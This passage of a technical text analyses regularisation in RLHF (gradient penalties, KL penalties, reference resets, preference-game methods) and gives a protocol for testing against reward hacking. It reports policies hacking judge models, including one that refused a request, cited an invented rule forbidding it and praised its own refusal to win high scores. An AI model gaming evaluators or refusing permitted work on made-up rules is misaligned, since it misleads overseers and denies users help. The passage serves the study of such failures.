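A penalty can also target the shape of the reward instead of the distance from a reference policy. In February 2026, Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, proposed maximising

$$J(\theta) - \gamma\,\|\nabla J(\theta)\|^2,$$

where J is the expected proxy reward. The extra term steers training towards flat regions, where small changes in the parameters hardly change the reward. Its gradient would normally require second derivatives, but the difference between the gradients at θ and at a slightly shifted point approximates it.

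The argument is that penalising the gradient leads to flat maxima in parameter space, where similar responses rarely get very different proxy scores. If true quality changes only gradually between similar responses, a sudden jump in the proxy score must be an error, so fewer jumps mean fewer errors. For example, if a judge gives a wrong answer a high score only when it has a certain format, a small change of format makes the score drop sharply.

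The proof assumes continuous responses with normally distributed noise, whereas text is discrete. It also needs a measure of similarity under which true quality changes slowly, but changing a single digit can make a mathematical answer wrong. The proof covers only sharp errors, not broad, smooth ones such as a reward model giving too much credit to long answers.

Ackermann and colleagues report that gradient regularisation worked better than a KL penalty in several settings. In RLHF, it achieved a higher win rate as judged by a GPT model. In mathematics, it kept the policy from concentrating on answer format under a rule-based reward, and from hacking a judge model. In one run without the regularisation, a 0.5-billion-parameter policy learned to hack a 1.5-billion-parameter judge, even though the judge was given the correct answer. The gradient norm rose as the true reward collapsed, which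 suggests using the norm as a warning sign that takes little compute. They also interpret periodic resets of the reference policy as an indirect form of the same regularisation.

This penalty does not help prove convergence, because it discourages the steep slopes that the PL condition requires away from the optimum. In the two-response example, where A earns 1 and has probability p, the regularised objective is p − γp²(1 − p)². For γ above about 5.2, it has a second local maximum at a low value of p. At γ = 10, training that starts at p = 0.01 stops at about p = 0.06, although always giving A would be best. Wherever the original gradient is zero, the penalty's gradient is also zero, so the penalty keeps every stationary point of the original objective. However, it can add new ones and change which one training reaches.

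### A test protocol

The hardest part of a test is finding an evaluator that the policy has not learned to fool. When Liu and colleagues let the smaller judges reason before scoring, the trained policies also got very high scores from the gold judge. A graph of those scores would have shown steady improvement, even though one policy had learned to refuse the request, cite an invented rule that forbade it and praise its own refusal. That policy also beat a baseline model about 90% of the time on a public creative-writing benchmark with GPT-4.1 as judge.

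1. **Choose an evaluator of a different kind from the training reward.** Hidden tests, exact answers and human ratings are better than a second model trained on similar data. Read at least 100 responses from the final model, whatever the scores say.
2. **Examine the reference policy first.** Sample its responses, record how often known exploits appear, and plot the highest proxy scores. If exploits are already common, a penalty towards this policy will preserve them. If the scores have a heavy tail, cap the reward before relying on KL.
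3. **Estimate where the exploit takes over.** Suppose good answers have a reference probability of p, and an exploit has a probability of q and scores Δ more. Under reverse KL, the two become equally common at β = Δ/ln(p/q). In the example used earlier to compare the four penalties, p is 0.299, q is 0.001 and Δ is 1, which gives β = 0.175. Express β and Δ on the same scale, after any normalisation of the rewards.
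4. **Sweep the coefficient.** The sweep described for the diversity test will do, provided it covers both sides of that estimate. Keep the learning rate fixed during the sweep and then repeat the most important runs at another, since in the multiplication task the learning rate decided whether hacking rose or fell.
5. **Save checkpoints and draw two graphs.** Plot true reward against KL from the reference policy, and true reward against proxy reward. With 1,000 prompts per checkpoint, the margin of error on a win rate is about three percentage points. Compare different types of penalty by their best true reward, not at equal KL. Gao and colleagues found that best-of-n sampling used much less KL than reinforcement learning for a similar relationship between proxy and gold scores.
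6. **Compare with early stopping.** Choose the best checkpoint of the unpenalised run on one set of prompts, and compare it with the best penalised checkpoint on another. If the curves of true reward against KL coincide, the penalty is only limiting distance. If the penalised run reaches a higher true reward, the penalty is doing something that early stopping cannot.
7. **Spend similar effort on the reward.** Li and colleagues compared two repairs to their checker that removed the same number of errors. Removing one wrong answer that worked on every problem gave an accuracy of 98.7%, while removing a different wrong answer from each problem gave 90.9%. Start with errors that the model already makes on many prompts.

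## Reducing the bias while keeping a guarantee

A small penalty coefficient causes little bias but adds little curvature, and most of the convergence bounds above get much worse as it shrinks. One solution is to start with a larger coefficient and lower it during training. Another is to keep the coefficient fixed and move the reference policy, so that the penalty stops pulling towards the starting model. Both can reach the optimum of the original objective, though that optimum is not always desirable.

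### Lowering the coefficient during training

Zeng, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *A Hessian-Free Actor-Critic Algorithm for Bi-Level Reinforcement Learning*, lower an entropy coefficient τ while a reward model and a policy learn together. Learning both together is a bilevel problem like SAIL's, and the exact gradient for the reward model requires second derivatives. Their algorithm avoids these by training two policies. One maximises the current reward plus the entropy bonus, and the other also gives a small weight w to the reward model's own objective. The difference between the two policies' reward gradients, divided by w, estimates the part of the gradient that comes from the policy's response to a change in the reward.

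All the updates happen in every step, but the policies have to learn faster than the reward model, or they would lag behind the policies they are supposed to track. Zeng and colleagues assume a PL condition whose constant is proportional to τ, so the policies catch up more slowly as τ falls, and the reward model has to be updated more slowly too. In their analysis, the ratio of the reward model's step size to the policies' step size has to shrink like (wτ)². The table shows how each quantity changes with the number of steps k.

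| | τ decays | τ stays fixed |
|---|---|---|
| Entropy coefficient τ | k^(−1/20) | Constant |
| Weight w | k^(−3/20) | k^(−1/6) |
| Step size for the policies | k^(−1/2) | k^(−1/2) |
| Step size for the reward model | k^(−9/10) | k^(−2/3) |
| Bound on the squared gradient | k^(−1/10) | k^(−1/3) |

The last row is the guarantee, leaving out logarithmic factors. It covers the best step so far and shows that training gets close to a stationary point, which need not be the best reward model. With a decaying τ, this is a stationary point of the original problem. With a fixed τ, it belongs to the regularised one. (The exponents printed for a fixed τ seem to break the (wτ)² rule. Exponents that obey it would give k^(−1/4) from the same inequalities, which is still much faster than k^(−1/10).)

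Removing the bias this way is very slow. The coefficient takes about a million steps to halve and 10^20 steps to fall tenfold. Making the bound ten times smaller takes 10 billion times as many steps, compared with 1,000 times as many at the k^(−1/3) rate.

Even this schedule is probably too optimistic for softmax policies. In the earlier two-response example, the PL constant is at most τp(1 − p) at the regularised optimum, where p is the probability of the better response. Halving τ from 0.1 to 0.05 divides this upper bound by about 44,000, not by 2. Zeng and colleagues point out that the constant is proportional to τ if every policy in training gives every action at least some fixed probability. But the original optimum gives inferior actions zero probability, so no such floor can hold as the policy approaches it. If the constant shrinks exponentially in 1/τ, the policy can track the regularised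 optimum only when τ falls no faster than about 1/ln k.

Whatever schedule takes τ to zero, the entropy-regularised optimum approaches the optimal policy with the highest entropy. If several responses tie for the best reward, a fading entropy bonus therefore leaves them equally likely, whereas a fading reverse KL penalty would leave them with the same relative probabilities as under the reference policy.

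Zeng and colleagues tested the decay on a 10 × 10 grid, where the upper level chose a goal position and the policy learned to reach it. Decaying τ gave a better value of the original objective than either a large or a small constant τ. They set τ to zero throughout their language-model experiment, so it provides no evidence about the decay or about entropy. In that experiment, small four-layer transformers learned to write cheerful tweets from the preferences of a rule-based sentiment analyser. The algorithm scored higher with the same analyser than standard RLHF and a simpler alternating method, which supports accounting for the link between reward model and policy.

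### Moving the reference in a preference game

To remove the bias of a penalised preference game, Wang, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *Magnetic Preference Optimization*, solve the game, make the solution the new reference, and repeat. After round n the policy satisfies

$$\pi_{n+1}(y) \propto \pi_n(y)\, e^{P(y \succ \pi_{n+1})/\tau}.$$

If a round leaves the policy unchanged, the exponential must be the same for every response the policy gives. All those responses then win equally often, as an equilibrium of the original game requires. Wang and colleagues prove that each round reduces the KL divergence from an equilibrium of that game to the policy, until the policy is itself an equilibrium.

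The table shows this for the earlier cyclic game, with τ = 0.1.

| Rounds solved | Probabilities of A, B and C | How often the best reply wins |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.80, 0.10, 0.10 | 85.0% |
| 1 | 0.39, 0.19, 0.42 | 59.9% |
| 2 | 0.29, 0.32, 0.39 | 54.8% |
| 3 | 0.32, 0.35, 0.33 | 50.8% |

If the reference stayed fixed, this coefficient would leave the policy at 59.9% however long it trained. Near the equilibrium, each round removes about two-thirds of the remaining distance. With τ = 1, a round removes only 4%, so halving the distance takes 17 rounds. The first of those rounds reduces the KL divergence from 0.511 to 0.498 but makes the policy slightly easier to beat, so the theorem's measure can improve when win rates don't.

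The paper's abstract describes the method as converging at a linear rate, but that rate comes from magnetic mirror descent and applies only within each round. The theorem for the sequence of rounds has no rate.

The version that Wang and colleagues ran on language models also differs from the one in the theorem. Within each round the policy plays against a frozen copy of itself, which is also the reference. The best response to that copy is

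$$\pi_{n+1}(y) \propto \pi_n(y)\, e^{P(y \succ \pi_n)/\tau},$$

with π_n in the exponent instead of π_{n+1}. This is one step of ordinary mirror descent with step size 1/τ, the method that spirals away from the equilibrium in the cyclic game. At τ = 0.2, the value in the safety experiments, each fully solved round would take a policy near the equilibrium about 76% further away. Real rounds stop early and real preferences may contain few cycles, so this need not happen in practice, but the theorem doesn't rule it out.

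In the safety experiment, a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model went through three rounds of self-play training. GPT-4o preferred its responses to those of the supervised starting model 52%, 70% and 80% of the time after successive rounds. Scores from a separate harmfulness model also improved steadily. A run with the same number of prompts but no self-play won only 30% of comparisons, with many ties. In the general-ability experiment, four rounds on Llama-3-8B raised the average across six benchmarks slightly, from 33.2 to 34.0.

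Keeping the reference fixed gave clearly worse results in their safety ablation, which they attribute to convergence to the wrong equilibrium. But a fixed reference also holds the model closer to where it started, and the ablation had no run with a fixed reference and a lower penalty coefficient. It therefore can't separate the benefit of moving the reference from the benefit of a weaker penalty.

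### A moving anchor that leaves the bias in place

Proximal-point methods also penalise distance from a recent policy, but they do not all remove the bias. Tiapkin, Calandriello and colleagues (2025), in *Proximal Point Nash Learning from Human Feedback*, keep the usual penalty towards the fixed reference policy and add a second one towards the policy from the previous round. When training settles, the current and previous policies are the same, so the second penalty and its gradient are zero. The policy therefore ends at the equilibrium set by the first penalty alone. (Tiapkin and colleagues contrast this with COMAL, an earlier method that moves its only reference and aims for the original equilibrium.)

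The second penalty makes each round easier to solve. In the cyclic game, a fixed coefficient of 0.01 and a moving one of 0.1 give each round a total coefficient of 0.11, but the final policy is the same as with the fixed 0.01 penalty alone. The best reply to that policy wins 50.7% of the time, whereas it would win about 60% if the fixed coefficient were 0.11.

Tiapkin and colleagues analyse policies with parameters, for which their guarantee for plain self-play holds only if the fixed coefficient is above a threshold. The moving anchor removes this threshold. They still assume an approximate PL condition, which they verify for tabular softmax and certain other well-behaved policies. The number of comparisons needed to get within ε of the penalised equilibrium grows like 1/ε² for tabular softmax with a single prompt and like 1/ε⁴ in the more general case.

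Their practical method, Nash Prox, uses a moving average of the model's weights as the second anchor. They trained a 4-billion-parameter Gemma 3 model and used a 27-billion-parameter one, which had no part in training, as the judge. Nash Prox won 56.3% of its comparisons with Online IPO and 53.4% with Online DPO, each with a margin of error of 1.7 points. The comparison with Online IPO is more informative because the two methods differ mainly in the second anchor. The gain is modest but unlikely to be noise. They left out Nash-MD and EGPO, which would have needed roughly 1,000 GPU-hours per configuration.

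### What resets do to a reward penalty

With an ordinary reward, resetting the reference has a simple effect. Solving the first stage with a reverse KL penalty multiplies each response's reference probability by exp(r/β). If the result becomes the new reference, the second stage multiplies by the same factor again. After k stages,

$$\pi_k(y) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,\left(e^{r(y)/\beta}\right)^k = \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\, e^{r(y)/(\beta/k)}.$$

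This is exactly the optimum of a single run with coefficient β/k, as Ackermann and colleagues also derive. A run logged at β = 0.3 throughout can therefore have, after ten solved stages, the same target as a single run with β = 0.03.

The next table applies this to the four-response example, in which a rare exploit gets the highest proxy reward. The last column shows the results with a chi-squared penalty at the earlier coefficient of 0.152.

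| Stages solved | Equivalent β | Average proxy reward | Average true reward | Exploit's share | Exploit's share, chi-squared |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.305 | 1.00 | 0.77 | 7.5% | 0.7% |
| 2 | 0.153 | 1.70 | −0.40 | 70% | 2.8% |
| 3 | 0.102 | 1.98 | −0.97 | 98% | 12% |
| 4 | 0.076 | 2.00 | −1.00 | 99.9% | 46% |

Resets remove as much protection against cheating as they do bias. A single reset turns a mostly honest policy into one that mostly cheats. This takes longer with a chi-squared penalty, which limits how much the probability of a rare response can grow in one stage. But each reset makes the exploit less rare, and a fifth stage would give it all the probability.

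Resets don't keep convergence fast either. In the two-response example with β = 0.5 and a uniform starting reference, halving the distance to each stage's target takes 16 steps in the first stage, 98 in the second and about 700 in the third, because the worse response becomes rarer with each stage.

### Why resets sometimes beat a weaker penalty

Resetting the reference k times with a coefficient of β has the same optimum as using β/k without resets, but Ackermann and colleagues found in February 2026 that the resulting models can differ in quality. They trained a 1-billion-parameter Pythia model to summarise Reddit posts and measured true quality with a larger gold reward model. One run used a coefficient of 0.3 and reset the reference every 200 steps. The other used 0.06 and never reset it. After 1,200 steps, both had similar proxy rewards, as the formula predicts, but the run with resets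 had a much higher gold reward.

The resets outperformed every fixed coefficient tested. They also outperformed a schedule that kept the original reference and lowered the coefficient to β/i in stage i, even though that schedule has the same optimum as the resets at every stage. The schedule did beat a constant coefficient, which gives some practical support for decaying the coefficient.

The proposed explanation is that resetting the reference acts as indirect gradient regularisation. After each reset, the reward rises quickly and the gradient norm spikes. If training continues after the reward levels off, the gradient norm falls, and the reward becomes less sensitive to small random changes in the parameters. The proxy reward model also gets better at predicting the gold model's preferences between the policy's own responses. The next stage then starts in a region where the proxy is more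 reliable, and the new reference keeps the policy near that region. Longer stages gave better results, which fits this explanation. However, these quantities moving together does not establish that the lower gradient norm and sensitivity make the proxy more accurate.

The penalty in their code suggests another possible cause. They put the TRL library's standard KL estimate in the loss. For GRPO, that estimate is normally k3, whose gradient is closer to forward KL's, and the β/k formula does not hold for forward KL. Many small stages with almost any of these penalties approach the reverse KL optimum, because the penalties behave alike for small changes. In the four-response example, five forward KL stages with a coefficient of about 2.07 reach an average proxy reward of 1 with the exploit at 17% and a true reward of about 0.5, compared with 35% and −0.05 for a single stage. So the two runs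 may have had different optima, and that difference may explain some of the advantage. Repeating the experiment with k1 in the reward would test this.

The advantage also depends on the setting. The table gives win rates against reference responses, with the coefficient tuned for each method.

| Task and judge | Model | Fixed reference | Resets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reddit summaries, gold reward model | Pythia 1B | 62.2% | 78.1% |
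| | Pythia 2.8B | 68.5% | 76.4% |
| | Qwen2.5 0.5B | 54.1% | 70.2% |
| | Qwen2.5 1.5B | 82.5% | 82.0% |
| AlpacaFarm instructions, GPT-4.1 nano | Qwen2.5 0.5B | 16.9% | 17.4% |
| | Qwen2.5 1.5B | 27.6% | 27.1% |
| | Qwen2.5 3B | 52.8% | 49.2% |

Resets helped greatly in three of the four summarisation settings but hardly at all on general instructions. When Ackermann and colleagues repeated the whole pipeline for the 1.5-billion-parameter model on AlpacaFarm, resets beat the fixed reference in only one of three runs, the one with the most accurate reward model. The AlpacaFarm runs lasted at most 1,000 steps and used early stopping, which may have left too little time for the late part of each stage, when the benefit arises according to the explanation. Resets are worth trying but are not a dependable defence against reward hacking.

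### When to remove the bias

It makes sense to remove the bias when the original objective is what the team wants and the penalty is there only to help the optimiser. Rewards based on exact answers or thorough hidden tests come closest to such an objective. Even then, the size of the bias is worth calculating first. With pass-or-fail rewards, a reference pass rate of 1% and β = 0.1, the regularised optimum falls less than half a percentage point short of a perfect pass rate, so neither a schedule nor resets could gain much. For a problem that the reference policy solves once in a million attempts, the same coefficient would leave a pass rate of about 2%, and removing the bias would matter a great deal.

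The case for removing the penalty is often stronger in preference games, because the bias shrinks only in proportion to the coefficient. It still depends on an accurate preference model, since the equilibrium policy of a flawed model can also exploit that model's flaws. The penalty on a safety multiplier is the clearest candidate for removal, because its bias directly violates the safety requirement.

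The bias is worth keeping when the reward comes from a learned model or a judge that the policy could exploit, or when the reference policy has qualities the reward doesn't measure, such as fluency or a range of styles. In these cases, a team that only needs more stable training can add a moving anchor while keeping the fixed one, as Tiapkin and colleagues do.

Resets can still be useful with an imperfect reward if the team treats the number of resets as part of the penalty's strength. That means measuring true reward after every stage and keeping the original model to measure KL against, since the KL in the training log returns to zero at each reset. It also means checking the policy for exploits before it becomes the new reference. In the four-response example, the first reset raises the exploit's share of the reference from 0.1% to 7.5%, and the penalty then helps preserve the exploit.
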